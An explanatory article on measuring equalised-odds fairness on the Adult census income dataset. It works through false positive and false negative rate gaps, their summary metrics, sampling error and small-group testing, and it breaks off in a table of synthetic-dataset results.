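# Equalised odds on the Adult income data: measuring gaps in false positive and false negative rates between groups

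## Error rates, equalised odds and the Adult income data

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are programs that sort people or things into categories. A bank's classifier might sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. It will wrongly label some reliable applicants as likely to default, and some who would default as likely to repay. Equalised odds requires each kind of mistake to be equally common in every group, for example among women and men. The characteristic that defines the groups, here sex, is called the sensitive attribute.

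Researchers have tested the criterion mostly on one dataset, Adult, which describes 48,842 Americans who answered a government survey in 1994. The task is to predict who had an income above $50,000 from facts such as age, schooling and occupation.

### Counting mistakes in one group

Take 100 women, invented for the purpose. Twenty of them truly are high earners, so their true label is positive, and the other 80 are negative. (The words carry no praise or blame. "Positive" only means the outcome that the classifier is looking for.) The classifier picks out 16 women as high earners and is right about 12 of them. A table called a confusion matrix holds the whole result:

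| | Predicted high earner | Predicted low earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly a high earner | 12 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 20 |
| Truly a low earner | 4 (false positives) | 76 (true negatives) | 80 |
| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of low earners the classifier labels as high earners, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of high earners it labels as low earners, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. Many papers instead report the true positive rate, which is one minus the FNR, or 60% here. The denominator of both error rates is a row total, the number of people who truly belong to a class.

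Positive predictive value (PPV) is calculated by dividing by a column total. The classifier picked out 16 women, of whom 12 are high earners, so their PPV is 75%. Equalised odds restricts only the two rates calculated from row totals, so it places no requirement on the PPV.

The base rate, the share of the group whose true label is positive, is 20% here. A low base rate makes accuracy a poor guide. The classifier above labels 88 in 100 women correctly, but a classifier that called every woman a low earner would still label 80 correctly, with an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100%.

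### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers do not produce a yes or a no directly. They give each person a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction is positive if the score lies above a cut-off, the threshold. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the choice trades one kind of mistake for the other. Suppose the matrix above came from a threshold of 0.5. Other thresholds on the same scores might give this:

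| Threshold | True positives | False positives | True positive rate | FPR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 1 | 30% | 1.25% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 16 | 14 | 80% | 17.5% | 53% |

Lowering the threshold correctly identifies more high earners but also misclassifies more low earners as high earners. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the FPR for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the classifier predicts nobody positive to the corner where it predicts everybody positive. The further it bows towards the top left, the better the scores separate the two classes. Each group has its own ROC curve, and a threshold corresponds to one point on each.

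### The criterion in symbols

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction (1 for positive and 0 for negative in both cases) and A for the sensitive attribute. Equalised odds holds when Ŷ is independent of A given Y. In words: once you know whether a person truly is a high earner, learning the person's sex tells you nothing more about what the classifier predicted. With two groups and two labels this comes to a pair of equations:

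P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal false positive rates (the y = 0 case) and equal true positive rates (the y = 1 case), which also makes their false negative rates equal.

Equality of opportunity is a weaker criterion that keeps only the equation for y = 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man, Y = 1)

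Equal opportunity suits cases where the positive label is the desirable one, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay then have the same chance of getting the loan whatever their group, but the criterion doesn't constrain how often people who would default get one.

Demographic parity ignores the true label altogether:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = man)

A second invented group shows that a classifier can meet equalised odds and still fail demographic parity. The group has 100 men, 40 of them high earners, and the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates as before. It finds 24 of the 40 high earners (an FNR of 40%) and wrongly picks 3 of the other 60 men (an FPR of 5%). Equalised odds holds exactly, but demographic parity fails because the classifier has predicted 27 men positive against 16 women. A perfect classifier would also meet equalised odds, but would fail demographic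 parity by more, with 40 men and 20 women predicted positive. A classifier that predicts "low earner" for everyone is useless but satisfies all three criteria, because none of them measures whether a classifier is any good.

The FPR gap is the false positive rate for women minus the rate for men, and the FNR gap is the same difference in false negative rates. Both can be positive or negative. A negative FPR gap means that the classifier mistakes low-earning women for high earners less often than it does low-earning men. A positive FNR gap means that it mistakes high-earning women for low earners more often than it does high-earning men. The gap in true positive rates is the FNR gap with its sign reversed. Many papers combine the two gaps into a single number, the equalised-odds gap. Here it means the larger of the two absolute gaps, but definitions vary. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021),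 in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, add the two absolute gaps, so their measure runs from 0 to 2 and is not directly comparable with a maximum from another paper.

### Two proposals in 2016

Two teams proposed the criterion at the same time. Hardt, Price and Srebro named it equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, a 2016 conference paper that also introduced equality of opportunity. They argued in part that a lender could satisfy demographic parity, then a common definition of non-discrimination, by choosing qualified applicants from one group and random applicants from another. They also stressed that outsiders can check equalised odds, because it depends only on the predictions, the true labels and the group memberships. An auditor needs two confusion matrices, eight numbers in all, and no access to the model's internals.

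Hardt and colleagues meet the criterion by post-processing, which leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores are turned into predictions. If the two groups' ROC curves coincide at every threshold, any single threshold gives equalised odds. Usually they don't, so the method sets a separate threshold for each group, aiming to give both the same pair of error rates. If the curves cross only at a poor point, or nowhere useful, the classifier chooses at random between two thresholds for some group. This reaches points below that group's curve, but it makes some people's predictions depend on chance.

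Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, describe Hardt's work as concurrent with their own. They coined the term "disparate mistreatment" for differences in misclassification rates between groups. The term is somewhat broader than a breach of equalised odds, since it also covers differences in the overall error rate and in rates that divide by the column totals, such as the false discovery rate (one minus the PPV). Equalised odds is equivalent to having no disparate mistreatment in either the FPR or the FNR.

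Their illustration has six fictitious pedestrians, three men and three women, whom police may stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the men and two of the women are armed. One classifier stops all three men and two of the women. Its FPR is 100% for both sexes because it stops the one unarmed man and the one unarmed woman. Its FNR is zero for men but 50% for women, because it misses one of the two armed women. Another classifier has an FNR of 50% for both sexes and keeps the FPRs equal, but it lets an armed man go and stops an unarmed woman with the same recorded features. A classifier can therefore have equal error rates across groups and still treat two people with identical recorded features differently.

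Post-processing with group thresholds requires each person's sex or race at the moment of decision, which may be unavailable or unlawful to use. To avoid this, Zafar and colleagues built the requirement of equal error rates into training. Their method measures how far misclassified people fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and looks for an accurate classifier that keeps the covariance between this measure and the sensitive attribute close to zero. They use the covariance as a proxy for the difference in error rates, which is much harder to optimise directly.

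### Where Adult comes from

Adult is twenty years older than the criterion and was not created to study fairness. Barry Becker, who worked at the computer company Silicon Graphics, extracted the records so that people could compare learning algorithms on realistic data. He and a colleague, Ronny Kohavi, donated them in 1996 to a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. The archive's entry, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), gives the source only as "the 1994 Census database", which is ambiguous because the US Census Bureau publishes several databases.

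In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced Adult to the March 1994 Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official US unemployment figures, by comparing it column by column with Census Bureau files. Thirteen of the 15 columns matched exactly, and country of origin very nearly did. Becker had kept people older than 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income above $100.

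Fourteen of the columns are attributes from which a model may predict:

- age, sex, race and country of origin
- education, recorded twice, as a name and as a number
- marital status, and relationship to others in the household
- occupation, class of worker (private, self-employed, government and so on) and weekly hours
- capital gains and capital losses
- a survey weight called fnlwgt, which Census Bureau statisticians used to scale the sample up to the population

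The weight does not describe the person, and many papers drop it. The relationship column is a subtler problem, because two of its values are "husband" and "wife". *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) removes the column because it treats those values as near-perfect predictors of sex. Deleting the sex column alone therefore does little to prevent a model from inferring a married person's sex.

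The fifteenth column is the label, which records whether income exceeded $50,000. Income here means adjusted gross income, according to documentation that Le Quy and colleagues quote, whereas a larger sister dataset from the same survey uses total personal income. Respondents gave the answers themselves, and the Census Bureau has long worried that people under-report what they earn. The cut-off was high for its time. Ding and colleagues put the median income in 1994 at $26,000, and $50,000 at the 76th percentile. Moving the cut-off changes the measured gaps between groups a good deal.

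The Adult data come randomly split into a training file of 32,561 people and a test file of 16,281. A model's error rates should be measured on people who were not in its training data. Some researchers make their own split, and many first remove the 3,620 people with a missing value, usually occupation or class of worker. This leaves 45,222 people and raises the overall base rate from 23.9% to 24.8%. Two papers that report results "on Adult" may therefore be based on slightly different sets of people.

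### How it became the usual test case

The earliest fairness paper that Ding and colleagues could find using Adult is Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy's *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009). Adult appealed because it contained sensitive attributes. The paper aimed to build a classifier whose predictions are independent of a chosen binary attribute, a criterion known as demographic parity. A much-cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues on learning fair representations pursued the same goal on the same dataset. By the time equalised odds was introduced, Adult was already the obvious dataset to test it on.

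The two main free packages of fairness metrics and methods, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, then entrenched the use of Adult by including it among a handful of standard examples, so it is often the first dataset a newcomer loads. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 fairness papers using it by 2021. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) made a stricter count in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, covering 558 articles from major conferences and workshops between 2014 and mid-2021. Adult appeared in 118 of them, and COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' risk scores from Florida, appeared in 81. No other dataset appeared in more than 35.

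Fabris and colleagues were unimpressed by the reasons for Adult's popularity. They call the prediction task contrived, since it is hard to see who would need to guess a person's income bracket from such facts. They attribute the dataset's popularity largely to its use in early work, which gave later researchers a strong incentive to keep using it. They grant that it has some merits, since the records come from actual people and include sensitive attributes, and the base rates differ between groups. Trained interviewers also collected the data from a sample meant to represent the US population, which is not true of many machine learning datasets.

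Researchers still use the Adult data despite the criticism. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) tests a new training method on Adult and on newer census data, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) lists Adult among the datasets central to the field.

### Who is in the data

Adult contains 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so women make up about a third. Respondents reported their own sex, but the column allows only two values, female and male. It is not obvious why women are so scarce in a sample drawn from a representative survey. Fabris and colleagues warn that Becker's filters may have skewed the sample.

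The base rate also differs sharply by sex, at 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women (Barach, 2026, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*). The table's base rates for the three largest racial groups are 100% minus the share of low earners that *FairTest* (2015) reports for each group.

| Group | Share of Adult | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 66.9% | 30.4% |
| Women | 33.1% | 10.9% |
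| White | 85.5% | 25% |
| Black | 9.6% | 12% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 3.1% | 27% |

(Fabris and colleagues mention a 93% share of low earners among Black people, which would put the base rate at 7%. That fits neither *FairTest* nor the finding of Ding and colleagues that $50,000 was the 88th percentile of Black incomes, so 12% looks right.)

The remaining racial categories, American Indian or Eskimo and "other", hold fewer than 500 people each. Because such groups are small, many researchers reduce race to white and non-white. Barach does so and finds base rates of 25.4% and 15.3%. The non-white figure combines Black people, whose base rate is about half that of white people, with Asian people, whose base rate is slightly higher than that of white people. A gap between white and non-white error rates on Adult therefore mostly reflects the gap between white and Black people, made smaller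 by including the other groups.

Low base rates also explain why a model can seem to work especially well for women. Ding and colleagues found that an ordinary logistic regression reached 85% accuracy on Adult overall and 92.7% on the women. But predicting "low earner" for every woman would already score about 89%, while missing every woman who earned more than $50,000. Accuracy by sex mostly reflects the share of low earners in each group, so seeing whom the model gets wrong requires looking at the FPR and the FNR separately.

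The FNR for women is calculated from few people. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) counts 10,771 women in the training file, 1,179 of them high earners. That leaves 5,421 women in the test file, of whom just under 600 are high earners, compared with more than 3,000 high-earning men. If the test file has the same racial make-up as the whole dataset, it holds fewer than 200 high-earning Black people. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside when they defined the criterion, assuming that groups and labels are reasonably well balanced, which they are not in Adult. If a model misclassifies ten more of the high-earning women in the test file, their FNR rises by nearly two percentage points.

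## Computing the two gaps from one test set

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) prints both confusion matrices for a logistic regression on Adult, which makes it a convenient example. A logistic regression multiplies each attribute by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. This one uses every attribute except the survey weight, including sex, with ages sorted into bands. The paper proposes a way to narrow the gaps during training, but the counts below come from a version trained without it and cover all 16,281 people in the test file.

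| | Predicted low earner | Predicted high earner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, truly low earners | 4,711 | 120 | 4,831 |
| Women, truly high earners | 265 | 325 | 590 |
| Men, truly low earners | 6,907 | 697 | 7,604 |
| Men, truly high earners | 1,194 | 2,062 | 3,256 |

Dividing each count of mistakes by its row total gives the error rates:

- FPR: 120 / 4,831 = 2.5% for women, and 697 / 7,604 = 9.2% for men
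- FNR: 265 / 590 = 44.9% for women, and 1,194 / 3,256 = 36.7% for men

The FPR gap is therefore 2.5 − 9.2 = −6.7 percentage points, and the FNR gap is 44.9 − 36.7 = +8.2 points.

The model misclassified about one in 40 low-earning women as high earners, compared with one in 11 low-earning men. It missed nearly half of the high-earning women, but only a little over a third of the high-earning men. At the men's error rates, it would have missed 216 high-earning women instead of 265, and misclassified 443 low-earning women instead of 120. In both income groups, the model was less likely to predict "high earner" for women than for men.

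Other measures of the same predictions give different results. The model labels 92.9% of women correctly but only 82.6% of men, again mostly because of the women's lower base rate. Someone who checked only the PPV would find almost no disparity, since it is 73.0% for women (325 of 445 positive predictions) and 74.7% for men (2,062 of 2,759).

### One number from two gaps

Researchers usually want to combine the two gaps into a single figure, and they do so in several ways. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) takes the larger of the two absolute gaps. *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) takes their mean, while Le Quy and colleagues take their sum. The toolkit introduced in *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) also offers the "average odds difference", the mean of the differences in FPR and true positive rate, with the signs kept.

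| Summary | Calculation, in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger absolute gap | larger of 6.7 and 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Mean absolute gap | (6.7 + 8.2) / 2 | 7.5 |
| Sum of absolute gaps | 6.7 + 8.2 | 14.9 |
| Average odds difference | (−6.7 − 8.2) / 2 | −7.5 |

Three papers could therefore correctly report this model as 7.5, 8.2 or 14.9 points from equalised odds, depending on whether they use the mean of the two gaps, the larger gap or the sum. The mean and the sum always rank models in the same order, because the mean is half the sum, but the larger gap may rank them differently. For example, a model with gaps of 8 and 0 points is worse than a model with gaps of 6 and 6 by the larger gap, but better by the mean.

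The average odds difference needs more care. A group's true positive rate is one minus its FNR, so the formula comes to

average odds difference = (FPR gap − FNR gap) / 2

The average odds difference is zero whenever the two gaps have the same size and sign, even if both are positive and the model makes both kinds of mistake more often for women. In Zhang's counts, if the model wrongly picked out 841 low-earning women instead of 120 and nothing else changed, the women's FPR would rise to 17.4% and the FPR gap would become +8.2 points, matching the FNR gap. The model would be worse for women and no better for anyone, yet the average odds difference would go from −7.5 points to almost zero. The larger absolute gap would stay at 8.2 points, and the sum would rise to 16.5.

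The signed average measures whether a model leans towards positive predictions for one group. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) describe it this way in *FairBalance* and call a value of zero only a partial condition for equalised odds. They also report the difference in true positive rates, and equalised odds holds if both measures are zero. On the original counts, the signed average loses little information because both gaps come from the model's tendency to label women as high earners less often than men. It can mislead a researcher who uses it alone to judge a method that may have reversed one of the gaps.

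For more than two groups, Yu and colleagues add each group's true positive rate to its false positive rate, subtract the lowest total from the highest, and halve the result. A higher true positive rate can offset a lower false positive rate in a group's total, so this version can also be zero when equalised odds fails.

### Two metrics called EOD

"EOD" has two meanings in this literature. In *CAFP* (2026), it stands for equalised odds difference, which covers the gaps in both false positive and false negative rates. In *FairBalance*, it stands for equal opportunity difference, which is the gap in true positive rates alone.

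On Zhang's counts, the equal opportunity difference and the equalised odds difference are both 8.2 points if the latter is defined as the larger absolute gap, because the FNR gap is larger than the FPR gap. If the model instead missed high-earning women as often as high-earning men, with the FPRs unchanged, the equal opportunity difference would be zero and the equalised odds difference would be 6.7 points. Both measures can be abbreviated to "EOD", so readers cannot interpret a table with that heading unless they have the formula.

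Even the full name can mislead. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, use an "Equalized Odds Difference" to compare methods on FairGround, their collection of 44 datasets. The formula printed in the appendix is

EOD = max over g of P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = g) − min over g of P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, S = g)

where S is the sensitive attribute and g runs over the groups. Both terms condition on y = 1, so the formula compares true positive rates and never touches the FPR. As printed, it is the equal opportunity difference under the other metric's name. This may be no more than a slip in the write-up, since the authors' code produced the results and the formula did not. But anyone who reimplements the metric from the appendix will measure half of equalised odds.

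### How far another sample could move the gaps

The 16,281 people in the test file are a sample. The same model would have had somewhat different error rates on another sample from the same population, and the standard error is the usual measure of that variation.

Suppose the model misses each high-earning woman with probability p, independently of the others. One such outcome, missed or not, has variance p(1 − p). The measured FNR is the average of n outcomes, which has variance p(1 − p)/n. The men are different people from the women, so the chance errors in the two rates are independent, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. Its square root is the standard error of the gap:

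SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

where the subscripts stand for women and men. For the FNR gap this gives

√( 0.449 × 0.551 / 590 + 0.367 × 0.633 / 3,256 ) = √( 0.000419 + 0.000071 ) = 0.022

and for the FPR gap

√( 0.025 × 0.975 / 4,831 + 0.092 × 0.908 / 7,604 ) = √( 0.0000050 + 0.0000109 ) = 0.004

In large samples the estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution quite closely, and about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margins are thus ±4.3 points for the FNR gap and ±0.8 for the FPR gap:

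| | Measured gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FPR gap | −6.7 points | −7.5 to −5.9 |
| FNR gap | +8.2 points | +3.9 to +12.6 |

Neither interval contains zero, so sampling chance is a poor explanation for either gap. But the true FNR gap could plausibly be anywhere from half to one and a half times the measured gap. Its margin of error is more than five times that of the FPR gap, mainly because only 590 women in the test file are high earners, and partly because a rate near 50% varies more from sample to sample than a rate near zero.

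Those 590 women account for about 85% of the variance. Even with unlimited men in the test set, the margin would shrink only from 4.3 points to 4.0. Reducing it to ±1 point would require a test set about 19 times as large, with some 11,000 high-earning women, but the whole of Adult has fewer than 1,800.

The FNR gap is 1.6 points larger than the FPR gap in absolute value, but that difference has a standard error of 2.3 points, so the test set is too small to show which gap is really larger. The model's equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the two, is the FNR gap in this sample but could be the FPR gap in another.

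This standard error applies to one finished model. Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) distinguish it, in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models*, from the uncertainty that comes from estimating and selecting the model, which would show up if someone retrained it on other data. The formula also assumes that the test records are independent draws, which is only roughly true of a household survey, where two members of one family may both appear. For both reasons, the margins are best read as a minimum.

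### Why absolute gaps come out too large

A signed gap is right on average across many test sets. If the true FNR gap is zero, half of all test sets will have a small positive gap and half a small negative one, so the errors cancel. They no longer cancel if we take absolute values, because a chance gap of −2 points becomes +2.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. When a normally distributed estimate has a true mean of zero, its average absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard error. With a standard error of 2.2 points, a model with no FNR gap at all will show an absolute gap of about 1.8 points on average. The distortion fades as the true gap grows, since fewer samples land on the wrong side of zero:

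| True FNR gap | Average absolute gap measured |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 points |
| 2 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 points | 4.1 points |
| 8 points | 8.0 points |

The correction is negligible for Zhang's unconstrained model. It matters for models that have already been made fairer, because their true gaps are small. On a test set like this one, a method that achieved equalised odds perfectly would still score about 1.8 points on the larger absolute gap and about 2.1 on the sum, so a reported gap of 2 points may not reflect any true gap.

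Averaging the signed gaps over many random splits, and then taking the absolute value, removes most of the upward bias. Taking the absolute value on each split before averaging does not, because each absolute gap tends to be too large.

Sampling error inflates the measured gap more when many groups are compared. The gap is often summarised as the highest group rate minus the lowest, which can never be negative. If ten groups each have 100 high earners and a true FNR of 40%, each measured rate has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the highest will exceed the lowest by about 15 points on average, even though the true gap is zero.

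### Small groups by sex and race

A model can have similar error rates for women and men, and for black and white people, but still do badly for black women. Checking for this requires splitting people by sex and race together, into what researchers call intersectional groups. In Adult these groups quickly become very small, and the FNR is calculated only from the high earners in each. For a group with 50 high earners and an FNR of 40%, the margin of error is nearly ±14 points, and the margin on the gap between that group and another is larger still.

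With still fewer people, the standard error formula breaks down. If a subgroup has 12 high earners and the model finds them all, the measured FNR is zero, so p(1 − p) and the standard error are zero too. The resulting interval has no width, which implies certainty that the model never misses a high earner in the group. But a model that misses 20% of such people would still find all 12 about 7% of the time.

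The bootstrap is a popular alternative. It draws many samples of the same size from the original sample, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies among them. It fails here too, because if none of the 12 people is a false negative, no resample will contain one, and the bootstrap interval will also have zero width.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares each subgroup with everyone outside it, using a method that depends on the subgroup's size. For demographic parity, the test counts the people predicted positive and negative inside the subgroup and outside it. For equality of opportunity, it uses the same four counts among high earners only. If each count is at least 30, the test uses a formula based on the normal distribution. Zhang's counts for the FNR are all well above 30, at 325 and 265 for women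 and 2,062 and 1,194 for men.

If any count falls below 30, the test switches to a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior, a description of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. The default prior is flat, meaning it treats every combination of the four probabilities as equally likely, and using it amounts to adding one to each count. The computer then draws many sets of probabilities that fit the adjusted counts, calculates the gap for each, and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If that interval excludes zero, the test reports a disparity. For the 12 high earners above, the same calculation replaces an FNR of exactly zero with a more sensible range of 0.2% to 25%.

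Ferrara and colleagues tried this on Adult with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They divided people by race, sex and four age bands, and repeated the audit on 20 random splits. The table gives their 95% intervals for four groups, in percentage points. They measured the gap in the share predicted positive, which is demographic parity, but the arithmetic is the same for error rates.

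| Group | People | Normal formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

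For the two larger groups, the choice of method makes little difference. For the two girls, the normal formula and the bootstrap both give an interval just over one point wide. With either method, one would report a disparity of 20 points based on two people. The Bayesian interval is 68 points wide and contains zero.

The Bayesian interval for so small a group depends on the prior. A flat prior is centred on a 50% rate of positive predictions, well above the usual rate on Adult, so it pulls the interval upwards. With priors built from the training data instead, the interval for the two girls ran from −24.0 to +1.4 points with the weakest prior and from −19.5 to 0.0 with the strongest. These intervals don't show how the model treats such girls in general, because with two people the prior mostly determines the interval.

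The cut-off of 30 seems safe. Over all splits and subgroups of Adult, the test found 1,097 disparities with a cut-off of 30, and between 1,096 and 1,098 with any cut-off from 10 to 1,000. With a cut-off of 1, which uses the normal formula for almost everything, the total rose to 1,159. The extra 62 are mostly false alarms like the one in the example of the two girls.

Ferrara and colleagues also compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed limit, which they set at 10 points. On Adult, the fixed limit flagged some small groups whose gaps could easily be due to chance and missed a large group whose gap was under 10 points but clearly real. Their intervals were consistently wider for equality of opportunity than for demographic parity, as expected, because equality of opportunity excludes low earners.

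A statistical test cannot detect a disparity in a group that is too small. The authors calculate that if a model predicts 90% of the population negative, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all predicted negative, before a test can show at the 5% level that it is at a disadvantage. In a smaller group, even the most extreme result could be due to chance. They call this minimum size the resolution limit. Below it, a finding of "no significant disparity" is no evidence for or against fairness.

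### Significant excess

Researchers who compare models want a number rather than a test's yes or no. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses the same intervals to define one, the *significant excess* of a gap. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's 95% interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. It measures how much of the gap remains after allowing for sampling error.

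On Zhang's counts, the FNR gap has an interval of 3.9 to 12.6 points, so its significant excess is 3.9. The FPR gap has an interval of −7.5 to −5.9, so its excess is 5.9. The measured FNR gap is larger, but the FPR gap has the larger excess because it is based on many more people. Significant excess therefore mixes the size of a disparity with the strength of the evidence for it. It also depends on the size of the test set, and it understates disparities in small samples, where absolute gaps exaggerate them. With a quarter as many people, the margin on the FNR gap would double to 8.7 points, and the same measured gap of 8.2 points would score zero.

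The paper audits Adult across groups defined by race, sex, four age bands and whether a person was born in the United States, taken singly and in every combination. The researchers trained on only a tenth of the data, 4,522 people, and tested on the rest, so the test set is large. For an unconstrained neural network, they could compute a gap in true positive rates for about 221 subgroups, and the gap was significant in about 61.

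That count is adjusted for the number of tests. If a model treated all 221 subgroups alike, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about 11 of them by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests, to limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups. The remaining 160 subgroups may also have disparities, but many had too few high earners to tell.

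The same paper introduces a training method, SAFER (Significance-Aware Fairness Regularizer). Its starting point is a complaint about earlier methods, which add a penalty for every disparity they see in the training data. In a subgroup with five high earners the disparity is mostly noise, and a model that gives up accuracy to remove it gains nothing when it meets new people. SAFER penalises only the part of a disparity that exceeds what noise could explain. It works roughly as follows:

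1. Training needs quantities that change smoothly as the model changes, and a yes-or-no prediction jumps. SAFER replaces it with a steep curve that runs from 0 to 1 around the threshold.
2. From these softened predictions it works out each subgroup's true positive rate and the rate for everyone else, and measures the strength of the evidence that they differ with a likelihood-ratio statistic. This compares how well the data fit two separate rates with how well they fit a single shared one.
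3. It converts the statistic into a noise allowance for each subgroup and penalises the disparity above it. The allowance counts as fixed during each update, so the model cannot escape the penalty by making its own estimates look more uncertain.
4. A small extra penalty applies to all subgroups, in proportion to the evidence, to keep training moving when disparities are close to the allowance.

The likelihood ratio avoids a failure of the normal formula. When the researchers tried dividing each disparity by its ordinary standard error, groups in which the model found all or none of the high earners had standard errors close to zero, and so very large scores. These groups made up 2.7% of the total on Adult but accounted for 99% of the penalty.

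For the main comparison, the researchers trained each method at many strengths, kept the settings that at least halved the unconstrained model's mean significant excess (2.0 points on Adult), and picked the one with the lowest log loss. Log loss measures how good the predicted probabilities are and penalises confident mistakes heavily, so lower is better.

| Method | Log loss | Mean significant excess | At least halved? |
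|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 0.383 | 0.97 points | yes |
| Penalty on all squared disparities | 0.411 | 0.93 points | yes |
| FAIRRET, first version | 0.427 | 0.97 points | yes |
| FAIRRET, second version | 0.462 | 0.85 points | yes |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.477 | 1.57 points | no |
| Exponentiated gradient | 0.594 | 3.35 points | no |

(FAIRRET is a set of smooth fairness penalties. For the methods that never halved the excess, the table gives their lowest result. Adversarial debiasing is the method that Zhang and colleagues introduced, and exponentiated gradient trains a series of reweighted models.)

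SAFER lost the least prediction quality for the same reduction. But it had some advantage, because its penalty is a smooth approximation of the score the paper uses to rank the methods, while the other methods aim at different targets. The setting is also deliberately harsh, with only about five high earners in the training data for each subgroup audited. The comparison covers only true positive rates. An extension to equalised odds adds a similar penalty for the FPR, but these Adult results do not include it.

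It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from ignoring noise. When the researchers switched off the noise allowance on Adult, SAFER performed about the same at low penalty strengths and lost accuracy only at higher ones, including the one used in the table. Replacing the softened predictions with raw scores made SAFER worse over much of the range of penalty strengths. The rival penalties in the table all use raw scores, which could partly explain why they did worse. On an artificial dataset built to isolate the noise allowance, SAFER left less disparity in the well-documented groups at matched log loss, but the differences were not statistically significant.

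Caution about noise makes real gaps harder to detect in small groups. In the same artificial data, the researchers gave some subgroups a true positive rate 15 points lower. Their statistic detected this gap in about 9% of runs when a subgroup was designed with five high earners, in about half with 30, and in 95% with 120. A subgroup with five high earners would nearly always score zero despite a large and real disadvantage, and SAFER would do little to correct it. The paper recommends treating such groups as unresolved and publishing the raw gaps, intervals and group sizes next to the score. If people suspect harm in a group too small to test, it suggests collecting more data or looking at other kinds of evidence, such as which attributes the model uses and how an organisation acts on the model's predictions.

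## Why reducing one gap can widen the other

Lowering a group's threshold raises its FPR and lowers its FNR. The effect on the gaps also depends on the other group's error rates.

Suppose someone lowers the threshold for women and leaves the men's alone. The FPR gap, women minus men, moves upwards, and the FNR gap moves downwards. Whether that brings them closer to zero depends on their signs at the start:

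| Women compared with men | FPR gap | FNR gap | Effect of lowering the women's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower FPR, higher FNR | − | + | Both gaps shrink at first |
| Higher FPR, lower FNR | + | − | Both gaps grow (raising the threshold shrinks them) |
| Higher FPR, higher FNR | + | + | FNR gap shrinks, FPR gap grows |
| Lower FPR, lower FNR | − | − | FPR gap shrinks, FNR gap grows |

When the two gaps have opposite signs, the classifier predicts high income more readily for one group, and changing that group's threshold can reduce both gaps. When the gaps have the same sign, the classifier makes more of both mistakes in one group because it separates that group's high earners from its low earners less well. Changing that group's threshold then lowers one error rate but raises the other.

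### An artificial dataset for each pattern

Zafar and colleagues built one dataset in which the FPR and FNR gaps have opposite signs and another in which they have the same sign. Each has 10,000 invented people with two numerical features, divided equally between two groups and two classes. They trained an ordinary logistic regression, then retrained it with their covariance constraint on the FPR alone, the FNR alone, and both. None of these models used group membership to make predictions.

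In the opposite-sign dataset, the unconstrained model had an FPR of 14% in group A and 30% in group B, and an FNR of 31% in A and 12% in B. In the same-sign dataset, the FPR was 33% in A and 8% in B, and the FNR was 26% in A and 12% in B. The gaps below are A minus B, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Constraint | Accuracy | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite signs | none | 78% | −16 | +19 |
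| | FPR only | 75% | −1 | +1 |
| | FNR only | 75% | −1 | +1 |
| | both | 75% | −1 | +1 |
| Same sign | none | 80% | +25 | +14 |
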